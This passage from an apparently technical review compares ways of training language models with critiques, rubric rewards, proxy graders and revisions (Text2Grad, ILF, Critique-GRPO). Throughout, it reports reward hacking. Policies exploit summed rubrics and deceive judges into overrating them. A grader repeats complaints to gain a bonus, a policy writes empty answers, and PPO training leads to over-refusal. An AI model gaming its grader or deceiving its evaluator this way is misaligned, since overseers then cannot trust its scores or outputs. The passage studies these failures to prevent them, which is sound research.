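| Text2Grad without written reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

Text2Grad did best on all three, though not always by much. On HumanEval+, one of the four programming tests, it solved 61.6 per cent of problems against 61.0 for PPO (the paper's text gives the gain as 3.6 points, which doesn't match its own results). The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of location. PPO's reward model learned from preference pairs, while Text2Grad's learned from GPT-4o's annotations, so some of the gain may come from better information about quality.

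In the third row, GPT-4o marked phrases without first explaining its judgement, and the policy did worse than PPO on code and question answering. Wang and colleagues conclude that language feedback, and not just span labels, is essential. But both versions update the policy with token scores alone. The explanations improved the choice of phrases, much as reasoning improved the labels in Constitutional AI. On summaries, explaining first raised the accuracy of phrases marked good from 91.4 to 94.6 per cent, and of phrases marked poor from 92.9 to 95.7 per cent.

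Adding more scores did not improve the summaries. When scoring tokens individually, the annotator labelled about 70 per cent of them, including many function words, and ROUGE-L fell to 0.196. Giving nouns and verbs more weight than other words in a phrase resulted in a ROUGE-L of 0.237. Converting human feedback into phrase scores resulted in 0.286, almost as good as the result with GPT-4o's feedback.

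The location is also only as reliable as the reward model, which learned from GPT-4o's annotations. For code, 84 per cent of the tokens the model marked as bad were also marked as bad by GPT-4o, and the model found 71 per cent of the tokens GPT-4o had marked as bad. For general questions these figures were 46 and 22 per cent, so more than half of the model's negative marks disagreed with GPT-4o's annotations.

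### Scoring against a checklist

A rubric is a list of requirements for answers to a particular prompt. Someone writes it before the policy answers, so it isn't a critique, but a judge that checks an answer against it produces something close to one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, guided by a reference answer. A judge marks each criterion $c_j$ as 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer satisfies:

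$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. GRPO then applies the total score to the whole answer. If two answers fail different criteria of equal weight, they get the same reward.

Gunjal and colleagues report that training with checklists brought relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench over training with a judge that gives one overall mark without a checklist. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In the best variant, the judge received the whole checklist and gave a single mark, so the item scores were not combined in a fixed sum.

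Because the scores are summed, a policy can make up for failing a hard criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose a user reports chest pain spreading to the left arm. The essential criterion is to tell them to call an ambulance, and the important one is to explain that this may be a heart attack. Five optional criteria cover diet, exercise, smoking, blood pressure and a follow-up appointment. The weights of all seven criteria add up to 3.2.

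Answer A meets the essential and important criteria and scores $1.7/3.2$, or 0.53. Answer B explains the possible heart attack and covers all five optional topics, but never mentions an ambulance. It scores $2.2/3.2$, or 0.69. In a group of just these two answers, standard GRPO gives B an advantage of 1 and A an advantage of −1, so the update favours the more dangerous answer. Raising the chance of meeting each optional criterion from 20 to 100 per cent adds 0.375 to the expected reward, more than the maximum of 0.31 for mentioning an ambulance.

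### Experiments on gaming rubrics

A policy can exploit the judge's mistakes or the rubric's gaps. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science prompts, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected.

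With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. The most common mistake was giving credit for a multi-part criterion when the answer met only some of its parts. The training judge wrote an explanation for each decision, but the reward used only the decision.

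Using a better judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, and under 9 per cent was on criteria for correctness or penalties for unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and they describe the link between this imbalance and the decline as a correlation.

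Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed the over-optimisation curve directly. In medicine, a stronger judge's score for the policy peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. Their remedy removes a random subset of criteria from the reward at each step, so no single criterion always counts. In science, removing about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent. But the score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy. A continued decline is plausible because Yang and colleagues show that the method changes only the scale of the expected advantage.

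### Whether the sum is to blame

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the weighted sum by training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics. The model's coverage of HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness, scored on physicians' criteria that were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

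Edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases already showed the incentive. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

The experiment then kept the wording of the criteria and varied other parts of the training:

| Change to the training | Appropriateness |
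|---|---|
| None, weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Different weights | 25.3 |
| Shorter answers | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups that count only if all hold | 34.9 |
| One mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 |

In the chest-pain example, suppose the ambulance and the explanation form one group and the optional topics form another. Answer A still scores 0.53, but B now scores $1.5/3.2$, or 0.47. The grouping corrects the ranking because B no longer gets credit for the explanation alone.

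Even the best result in the table recovers less than 40 per cent of the lost appropriateness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining gap for its own method, a refined form of grouping, to the groups still being added together. Yet a version with only one group, and so nothing to add, reached just 36.9. This suggests that Mahmoud and colleagues are also right about missing criteria. Changing how the criteria are combined will not reliably penalise burying urgent advice under other material if no criterion forbids it.

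More recent methods therefore change the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects in a rubric before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. An objection such as "the emergency advice comes too late" can then become a criterion and affect later rewards.

### How much location and explanation survive

Text2Grad preserves the location of a fault when the fault lies in particular words and the reward model can find them, so it is more promising for code than for open-ended advice. Standard rubric rewards record which criterion failed but lose that information when the scores are summed, and they don't record where in the answer the failure occurred. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a method called SRaR that recovers some of the location by assigning rubric items to individual steps of mathematical reasoning.

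Scores preserve less of a critique's explanations. In one of Text2Grad's programming examples, the critique identifies two checks missing from a function that matches parentheses, and marks the faulty loop. The negative scores make that loop less likely but don't specify the missing checks, so the policy has to find them by sampling other programs. A rubric could include both checks as criteria, but the policy would still have to write a program that contains them to earn credit for them.

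## Graders trained on full critiques compared with graders trained on scores

A critique can influence training even if none of its words reach the policy, because it can change the grader that produces the score. In a May 2026 experiment, researchers trained some graders on an expert's full critiques and another on the expert's scores alone. With either kind of grader, the policy received only one number per answer, but it could game the score-only grader much sooner.

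### Stories, research plans and stand-in experts

The experiment used two tasks that have no answer key. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, read AI alignment research proposals and planned the best first experiment for each that one researcher could do in about a week.

Stronger models graded the work in place of human experts, with Claude Opus 4.1 grading the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 grading the plans. Each wrote a detailed critique, then discussed what score the work deserved, then gave a score from 0 to 100. The full text is called a grading trace.

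The expert graded only some of the answers, and a cheaper proxy grader scored the rest. The researchers first fine-tuned the proxy on a batch of the expert's traces, then trained the policy against it with a method much like GRPO. They paused training when over-optimisation set in or, in the fine-tuning runs, after a preset number of steps. The expert then graded fresh answers from the current policy, and the researchers updated the proxy on these graded answers before resuming policy training.

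The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, which is the policy's gain from training against the proxy divided by its gain from training directly against the expert. If direct training would raise the expert's average score for the policy from 40 to 60, and training against the proxy raises it from 40 to 50, the proxy recovers 50 per cent of the gap.

| How the proxy grader learned | Stories, % recovered | Plans, % recovered |
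|---|---|---|
| No training, only grading instructions | 8 | 39 |
| Updates to its prompt | up to 35 | up to 35 |
| Fine-tuning on full traces, less data | about 80 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning on full traces, most data | 100 | 100 |

For the prompt updates, a model compared the proxy's gradings with the expert's and wrote a new rubric, or the researchers added graded examples to the proxy's prompt. These updates helped with stories but not with plans, where the untrained grader was better than the updated ones.

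Fine-tuning needed more of the expert's time. The largest story run started with 20,000 graded stories and added 10,000 per round, while the smallest started with 3,000 and added 1,500. Fine-tuning the proxy on a small sample made it agree less with the expert, and reversing this took thousands of samples. Even so, for stories, full recovery took about a third as many expert gradings as direct training, and for plans, about a tenth as many.

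### Removing the scores, then removing the critiques

The researchers also tried leaving out the expert's scores. They showed the proxy a story and the expert's critique of it, and had the proxy write its own grading. They discarded any grading that mentioned the expert's critique and trained the proxy to produce the rest from the story alone. In a second version, the proxy also saw the expert's score and the expert's discussion of it. Both versions recovered about 80 per cent of the gap, as did direct fine-tuning on the same amount of data.

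The scores were therefore redundant once the proxy had the critiques. The critic's overall judgment may still have mattered, because a detailed critique of a story, like the comments in HelpSteer3, usually shows how good the critic thinks it is.

For the opposite test, the researchers discarded the critiques. They gave the proxy an extra output layer that produced a single number, and trained it to predict the expert's score using as much data as the largest story run. The policy over-optimised against this grader within 200 steps in every round. Each update corrected the grader's scores for the stories the policy was writing at the time, but the policy soon shifted to other kinds of story that the grader overrated. With the same amount of data, the grader trained on full traces supported rounds of 800 steps and recovered the whole gap.

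How a policy can game a scalar reward therefore depends on what the grader has learned. The policy received one number per story in both cases, but the two graders differed in which bad stories could earn a high number.

A further test also held the grader's format constant. The researchers trained a new policy from scratch against each of the full-trace graders from the first three rounds. The first grader had seen only stories from the untrained policy, while the other two had also seen stories written after some optimisation. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained policy's stories. After several hundred steps, the later graders agreed with the expert more than the first did, and only they recovered the full gap. Critiques of optimised stories had taught the later graders something that a test on the untrained policy's stories did not detect.

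### Advantage correlation

To follow this during training, the researchers measured whether the proxy and the expert would push the policy in the same direction. Let $A_{\text{pr}}$ be an answer's advantage under the proxy's scores and $A_{\text{exp}}$ its advantage under the expert's. Suppose a small update changes each answer's probability in proportion to its proxy advantage:

$$\Delta\pi(y \mid x) \approx \eta\,\pi(y \mid x)\,A_{\text{pr}}(x,y).$$

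Multiplying by the expert's score $R_{\text{exp}}$ and summing over answers gives the change in the expected expert score:

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{pr}}R_{\text{exp}}\big] = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{pr}}A_{\text{exp}}\big].$$

The two forms are equal because the proxy advantages for each prompt average zero, so subtracting the prompt's mean from the expert's scores makes no difference. Dividing by the standard deviations and averaging over prompts gives the advantage correlation:

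$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_{\text{exp}}A_{\text{pr}} \mid x]}{\sigma[A_{\text{exp}} \mid x]\;\sigma[A_{\text{pr}} \mid x]}\right].$$

Suppose the expert gives four stories on one topic 70, 60, 50 and 40, and the proxy gives them 80, 60, 70 and 50. The expert's advantages are 15, 5, −5 and −15, the proxy's are 15, −5, 5 and −15, and the correlation is 0.8. Later in training, the expert gives four new stories the same scores, but the proxy gives them 70, 50, 80 and 60. The correlation is now zero, so a small update should not, in expectation, change the average score the expert gives.

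Adding 20 points to the proxy's score for every story on this topic would not change the advantages or the update. It could change the correlation between raw scores across topics, which makes that correlation a less reliable predictor of what training will do.

The advantage correlation fell as the policy trained, and it tended to fall faster with graders that were easier to over-optimise. With the score-only grader, each grader update raised the correlation sharply, but it fell again within a few hundred steps. The correlation held up much better with the grader trained on full traces. When Haiku wrote research plans, over-optimisation came more suddenly, and further grader updates often did little to raise the correlation.

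Optimising a proxy reward can be unsafe even when it correlates positively with the true reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that training in simulated environments lowered this correlation, but that it usually remained high even while agents pursued the proxy at the expense of the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore defines a proxy by its positive correlation with the true reward under a starting policy, and counts it as hacked if optimising it leaves the true reward lower than that policy achieved. In its traffic example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for commuting time under normal driving, but a policy that optimises speed can do worse than typical human drivers.

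In the May 2026 experiment, the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive, and the small-step formula mostly predicted gains during these declines. One explanation the researchers suggest is that writing can get worse more abruptly than it gets better, for instance when stories become incoherent or far too long. Measuring the correlation precisely also takes on the order of 1,000 graded answers, which uses some of the expert time that a proxy is meant to save.

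### Whether the reasons made the difference

Unlike the score-only grader, the full-trace grader had learned from critiques and could write one before grading. Writing out reasons can by itself improve a verdict, as it did in Constitutional AI, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the expert's reasons.

A better control would be a grader that writes a critique before it scores, but is rewarded in training only for matching the expert's score. A stricter control would apply the same-verdict test to the grader's training data by swapping the expert's critiques between stories with the same score. The swapped critiques would have the same style, length and severity, but would often describe faults the story doesn't have. If a grader trained on them were just as hard to game, the expert's reasons would not explain the resistance.

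Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the first of these controls in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their "gold" judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and then from its scores. Others also reasoned before grading, but learned only from the scores. The table shows each smaller judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect, and how the gold judge's scores for policies changed as they trained against the smaller judge.

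| Smaller judge | Reasons before grading | Learned from | Agreement | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | No | Scores | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B with rubrics | No | Scores | 89.7 | Falls |
| 4B | Yes | Scores | 85.1 | Falls |
| 4B | Yes | Reasoning, then scores | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8B | Yes | Scores | 86.0 | Falls |
| 8B | Yes | Reasoning, then scores | 89.3 | Rises |

The two 4B judges differ by less than a point in agreement, yet policies trained against them went in opposite directions. Writing out reasons before grading was not enough to prevent over-optimisation. The 14B judge, which used rubrics the gold judge had written for each instruction, had the highest agreement, but policies still learned to exploit it. These results directly support the earlier caution about judging reward models by their accuracy on fixed answers.

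The policies' answers weaken what looks like strong support for training on reasons. Liu and colleagues found that the policies with high gold scores earned them by writing text that deceived the gold judge into overrating it. One policy did this consistently in the more than 100 answers they inspected, and it also deceived GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark. A smaller judge trained on a larger judge's reasoning may learn to make the same mistakes, so that a policy that fools one also fools the other.

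The same risk applies to the May 2026 results, because the expert that supplied the critiques also measured the recovery. A recovery of 100 per cent means that the expert rated the answers as highly as it did after direct training. A policy that fooled both graders would therefore also have counted as a success. There is no evidence that this happened with the stories or the plans, but human readers would be needed to rule it out.

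The experiment was also small. The researchers ran each method with only one or two random seeds, and runs on identical data varied noticeably, though less than the methods differed from each other. They tested the score-only grader only on stories. It collapsed within 200 steps in every round, which I'd guess is too consistent to be luck, but it's unclear how much of the collapse came from the missing critiques.

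### Rewarding a grader for human reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (RM-NLHF; Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the reasons from the effect of reasoning itself. It trains graders that read two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer. The usual training rewards a grader whenever its choice matches the human preference. With only two options, a grader with poor reasons can often be right by chance.

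To see how common this is, they compared graders' critiques with ones people wrote for HelpSteer3. When a grader chose correctly, its critique didn't match the human one in 26 per cent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a specialised 7B grader. These figures may overstate the problem, since a critique can identify a real fault that the human critic didn't mention.

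RM-NLHF adds a bonus for matching the human reasons:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output is badly formatted,}\\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong,}\\ 1 & \text{if only the choice matches,}\\ 1+\lambda & \text{if the choice and the reasons match.}\end{cases}$$

Another model, GPT-5 mini, checks whether the reasons match by extracting the main arguments from both critiques and computing an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the grader's arguments that the human also made) and recall (the share of the human's arguments that the grader found). The bonus requires an F1 score above 0.5.

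Suppose a human critic rejects the library summary because of the invented £2 million. A grader that rejects it for the same reason receives a reward of $1+\lambda$, while one that rejects it for its dull style receives 1, so the grader's training passes the same-verdict test. If a grader names the invented figure but adds two unfounded complaints, its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1. Its F1 score is then exactly 0.5, so the grader gets no bonus.

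Human critiques were available for only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs. For the others, an auxiliary model called MetaRM predicted the bonus. MetaRM's predictions became less accurate when its weights were held fixed, so it had to keep training as the grader changed.

Wang and colleagues compared RM-NLHF with an otherwise identical grader trained without the bonus. Both wrote critiques before choosing. The bonus raised average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 61.6 to 63.4 per cent (the paper prints 64.8 for the second figure, which doesn't match its seven results). The difference was larger when the graders were used to train policies. After 100 steps, four judge models preferred the policy trained with RM-NLHF in 52.3 per cent of comparisons and the other policy in 39.4 per cent. The preferred policy also wrote shorter answers, so longer answers don't explain the preference.

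This comparison is better evidence that the content of the reasons matters, because both graders could reason before choosing. However, 100 steps are too few to show whether RM-NLHF delays over-optimisation, and the judges were again language models.

The grader also learned to exploit the reward for giving reasons. When Wang and colleagues measured similarity by recall alone, the grader listed as many complaints as possible. When they used the F1 score, it eventually learned to repeat the same complaint, which raised its bonus while its choices got worse. They then told GPT-5 mini to give repetitive critiques a score of zero. GPT-5 mini's matching was correct about 86 per cent of the time on 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, so it could still make other mistakes.

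### Learning to rewrite the rejected answer

Collecting critiques is expensive, and a grader can learn more from ordinary preference pairs than which answer won. Zhou, Ji and colleagues, in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, presented at a conference in 2025, trained the reward model to produce the preferred answer as text. Given a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

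$$L = -\log P(y_w \mid x, y_l) - \log P(y_w \mid x, y_w).$$

The first term trains the model to turn the rejected answer into the preferred one, and the second trains it to leave a good answer unchanged. Zhou and colleagues call this language feedback, but the text is another answer to the prompt, with no explanation of what was wrong.

During policy training, a program converts the rewrite into token scores. Suppose the policy writes "The council voted to close the library, saving £2 million a year", and the reward model's version is "The council voted to close the library on its chair's vote." Every token through "library" scores +1. After that, the reward model predicts each next token from the policy's text so far, and the policy's token scores 0 if it matches the prediction and −1 if it differs.

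Zhou and colleagues compared this method with PPO using an ordinary reward model, on two summarisation tasks and one dialogue task about safety, with models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the new method's answers in 76.9 per cent of comparisons on average. When they added up the token scores and gave the policy one number per answer, the average fell only to 73.5 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from what the reward model had learned rather than from telling the policy where the faults were.

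Training on the summed score also didn't lead the model to use the common trick of gaining reward by writing longer summaries. In one of the summarisation datasets, the preferred summary was the longer one in 61 per cent of pairs. Ordinary PPO raised the 7B model's average summary length from 147 to 164, while training on the summed score lowered it slightly, to 144.

Scoring individual tokens mattered more in the safety dialogues, where ordinary PPO taught the models to refuse too often. A separate model's rating of the 7B policy's helpfulness fell from −2.7 to −12.2 under ordinary PPO, to −8.2 with the summed score, and to −4.0 with token scores. For the 2B model, the summed score was hardly better than ordinary PPO. A policy that gets one number for a whole answer can still learn that refusing is safe, even if the grader would have written a helpful and harmless reply.

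The token scores could also be gamed. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the negative scores, the 7B model learned to write nothing in 86 per cent of cases, because an empty answer has no tokens to penalise. Restoring the positive scores reduced the problem, because writing could then earn reward.

The preferred answer can give the reward model an example of better wording. But if the training data contains no critiques, the model still has to infer which differences between the two answers mattered, as Constitutional AI's preference model does.

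## Imitation learning from language feedback, where critiques become rewritten answers

Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) uses a critique to rewrite an answer, then trains the policy to produce the rewritten version. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues tested it on summaries in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). ILF resembles the revision stage of Constitutional AI, except that people write the critiques. The reason given in a critique helps determine which text the policy imitates. Critique-GRPO, a later method for mathematical reasoning, puts similar revisions back into a group of answers ranked by scalar reward.

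### From a critique to a training target

In each round of ILF, the policy answers a prompt and a person writes a critique of the answer. A language model uses the prompt, the answer and the critique to generate several revisions. A selector picks the revision that best follows the critique, and fine-tuning makes the policy more likely to produce that revision from the prompt alone. The next round starts with answers from the updated policy.

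For summaries, Scheurer and colleagues used a language model trained to follow instructions as the selector. They asked it whether each revision incorporated the feedback on the original summary. The revision's score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", averaged over five wordings of the question.

Let $y$ be the answer to prompt $x$, $c$ the critique, $z_1, \dots, z_N$ the revisions and $R$ the selector's score. The chosen revision and the loss are

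$$z^\ast = \arg\max_{z_i} R(x, y, c, z_i), \qquad L = -\log \pi(z^\ast \mid x).$$

The loss contains neither the critique nor the original answer, but $z^\ast$ still depends on the critique because both the revising model and the selector take it as input. ILF therefore passes the same-verdict test whenever a different reason in the critique leads to a different chosen revision.

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, ran a similar test on the revision step. They gave a code model programs that had failed their tests, each with either a human critique of that program or a critique of a different one. With ten attempts per program, the model's success rate was 13.8 per cent with the right critique and 4.0 per cent with the wrong one.

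A revision also shows the policy which words to use. In the Text2Grad example, penalising "£2" after "saving" raised the probability of "£1" more than that of "money". If a revision says "saving money", a small step of size $\eta$ instead changes the logit of "£2" by $-0.6\eta$, "£1" by $-0.3\eta$ and "money" by $+0.9\eta$, so both invented figures become less likely relative to "money".

### ILF as Bayesian inference

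Scheurer and colleagues also derive ILF as a form of Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior distribution and reweights it by evidence. The distribution that the policy should imitate is

$$q(z \mid x) \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\pi_{\text{old}}(z \mid x, y, c)\; e^{R(x,y,c,z)/\beta}\Big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy from the previous round, $y$ is one of its answers and $c$ is a critique of that answer. The prior consists of the revisions the model would write after reading the critique, and the selector's score provides the evidence. The algorithm alternates between improving $q$ and fitting the policy to it by minimising $-\sum_z q(z \mid x)\log\pi(z \mid x)$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the highest-scoring revision counts, which gives the loss above.

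The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same form, but feedback affects that policy only through the reward. In ILF, the critique also changes the prior, so it can make a good answer common among the candidates even if the policy would almost never have produced that answer without it. Even if the selector gave every revision the same score, the critique would still affect what the policy learned.

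The practical algorithm approximates this account. An exact version would correct for how often the revising model produces each text. Scheurer and colleagues can't compute that correction, so they assume good critiques make all sampled revisions about equally likely.

### How much a preference label can convey

*Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* (2023), a post by ILF's developers, argues that preference labels carry too little information. If a person prefers an attempt in which an agent ran to the right and reached a goal, the label doesn't show whether the direction or the goal mattered, just as the labels from the two judges of the shoplifting answers didn't show their reasons. A critique can state the reason.

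A label that picks one of two answers carries at most one bit. ILF's selector picks one of five revisions, which carries only slightly more, at most $\log_2 5$ or about 2.3 bits. Any larger advantage has to come from the text of the revisions, much of which the revising model supplies.

Annotators also needed about 183 seconds to write a critique and 62 to make a comparison, so a critique has to be about three times as useful to justify the time it takes. According to the post, the experiments did not show ILF to be more sample-efficient.

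### Experiments with summaries and programs

For the main experiment, annotators critiqued 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts, naming the most important shortcoming of each, which was missing content in 77 per cent of cases. A version of GPT-3 wrote five revisions of each summary, and Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the selected revisions for a single round. Evaluators then compared model-written summaries of 698 new posts with human-written ones.

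| Source of the summaries | Preferred to the human summary, % |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following GPT-3, no further training | 22.5 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the original summaries | 27.3 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on ILF revisions | 31.3 |
| ILF, then the best of 64 samples | 50.8 |

ILF's lead over imitating human summaries is small, given a standard error of 1.7 points on each figure. The last row, from a separate evaluation, shows the result when a reward model trained on preference labels chooses among 64 summaries. Using this reward model to choose among 64 samples from the instruction-following GPT-3 also beat ILF alone, though it takes far more computation per answer.

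Chen and colleagues applied ILF to short Python problems with a 6.1-billion-parameter model, using unit tests to select the revisions. They first trained a copy of the model to revise programs, using human critiques and repairs for 44 problems. This copy produced working revisions for 78 of 128 further problems that the original model had never solved. After fine-tuning on those 78 programs, the original model solved 36 per cent of held-out problems on the first attempt, up from 26 per cent. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own solutions gave 22 per cent, and fine-tuning on human repairs gave 33 per cent.

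When asked to delete specified words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 per cent of the time, and the next largest only 8.2 per cent. These models are several generations old, and Critique-GRPO has since obtained useful revisions from a model with 7 billion parameters.

Some of ILF's success may also have little to do with critiques, because a policy may learn more from targets that resemble its own output, however they were produced. The benchmark's solutions included more programs that were hard for the code model to predict than the revisions did, and revised summaries were likewise easier for GPT-3 to predict than human ones.

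Scheurer and colleagues measured the critique's contribution more directly by having the model revise summaries with and without it:

| Revised summary | Preferred to the original, % | Fixes the critique's main point, % |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 59.4 | 30.8 |
| With critique, random choice | 63.9 | 49.6 |
| With critique, selector's choice | 69.1 | 57.4 |

Asking for a better summary without giving a critique produced about half the gain in preference that revising with a critique did. The critique had more effect on which fault the revision fixed, but over 40 per cent of the selected revisions still missed the critique's main point. Fine-tuning gives these revisions the same weight as those that addressed it.

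### Changes the critique did not ask for

As the library example showed, training on a revision can reinforce errors that the critique doesn't mention. The revising model can also add new errors. Suppose a critic objects to the invented figure, and the revision reads "The council voted unanimously to close the library" when the vote was not unanimous. A selector that checks only whether the revision incorporates the feedback should still answer "Yes".

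A revision can also drop something the critic was happy with. A critique that names one fault usually implies that the rest can stay, but the training pair contains only the prompt and the revision, so it doesn't show which change the critic wanted.

To limit this, Chen and colleagues told annotators to make as few edits as possible when repairing programs, and discarded repairs that changed half the program or more. They trained the revising model on the remaining repairs, but the programs it wrote for training the policy only had to pass the tests. Tests can at least catch an unrequested change that breaks the program, if they cover the relevant behaviour.

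A good revision is also weak evidence of a good critique. When InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote both, its critiques were often irrelevant or wrong, and sometimes amounted to "Great job!", but many of the revised programs still worked. The policy then learns from correct programs that the critiques did not help produce.

### The ranking inside the selection step

*Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* argues that a policy trained on a learned reward will maximise it by any available means, while critiques guide how the policy should change. Within one round, ILF avoids this problem because its targets are fixed before fine-tuning starts, so the policy can't lower its loss by finding new answers that the selector overrates.

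But the selector has already ranked the revisions, and its mistakes become part of the targets. Human evaluators rated its choice above a random revision only 56 per cent of the time. Picking the longest revision did better, at 65 per cent, presumably because most critiques asked for more content. A selector that relied on length would score well on this test, but it would still favour longer summaries when they were already long enough.

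Repeated rounds can amplify a small mistake. Suppose 2 per cent of revisions contain the phrase "as the article makes clear", and the selector always picks a revision with the phrase when there is one, because it wrongly counts the phrase as compliance. With five revisions per prompt, $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 10 per cent, of the targets will contain the phrase. If the updated model then uses the phrase at that rate in its revisions, the share rises to 40 per cent in the second round and 92 per cent in the third. The policy drifts towards what the selector overrates, even though no step computes a reward for the policy.

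This calculation assumes that no critic objects. ILF has an advantage over training against a fixed reward model because each round brings new critiques, so a person who notices the phrase can ask for its removal. However, annotators who name only the most important shortcoming may not mention a minor habit for many rounds.

A reader of the post asked whether optimising hard for the revision that "best incorporates the feedback" leads to nonsense, as optimising hard for a reward can. The main experiments ran only one round, so they can't answer this. Preliminary tests of further rounds were promising, although the model sometimes forgot earlier feedback. Even one round of ILF moved GPT-3 further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than fine-tuning on human or original summaries did. Over-optimisation against reward models gets worse with this distance, but Scheurer and colleagues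 say it is unclear whether the same applies to language feedback.

### Critique-GRPO returns revisions to a ranked group

GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when every sampled answer fails. Critique-GRPO, which first appeared in 2025, uses revised answers in this case (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*). The policy answers a problem several times, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. If all the answers fail, the policy reads each one with a critique and writes a revision. The method adds some of the revisions to the group, choosing correct ones first, and subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.

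The best results came from seven original answers and one revision. If all seven original answers are wrong and the revision is correct, the average reward is 1/8, so the revision gets an advantage of 0.875 and each original answer gets −0.125. If the revision is also wrong, every advantage is still zero and the critiques have no effect on the weights.

As in ILF, training treats the revision as a response to the original problem, without the critique. The policy may consider parts of it very unlikely without that help. For a token with probability $p$, Critique-GRPO therefore replaces GRPO's usual probability ratio with $p/(p+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is 0.1. Differentiating this shows that the gradient of $\log p$ gets a weight of

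$$\frac{\gamma p}{(p+\gamma)^2}.$$

The weight peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 0.1 and falls to 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9, so the update concentrates on words to which the policy gave a low but not negligible probability. Zhang and colleagues also remove the KL penalty to let the policy move further towards the revisions.

### Bare verdicts, answers and step-by-step critiques

Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of critique. The first states only that the solution is incorrect, the second also gives the correct final answer, and the third, written by GPT-4o, examines the solution step by step. They first tested the critiques on a GRPO-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B that still failed all four attempts at 29 per cent of its training questions. The table shows the share of these questions the model could solve after receiving each kind of critique, and the average accuracy on eight benchmarks after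 full training with each kind.

| Critique | Failed questions solved, % | Qwen2.5-7B after training, % | Qwen3-8B after training, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Dr. GRPO) | – | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Verdict only | 7.1 | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Verdict and correct answer | 6.9 | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Step by step | 55.4 | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Dr. GRPO is a GRPO variant that does not divide advantages by the standard deviation. Feedback that gives only a verdict improves on it by about two fifths as much as step-by-step critiques do. So a good part of the benefit comes from letting the policy try again and training it on its successes, which requires no explanation of the verdict.

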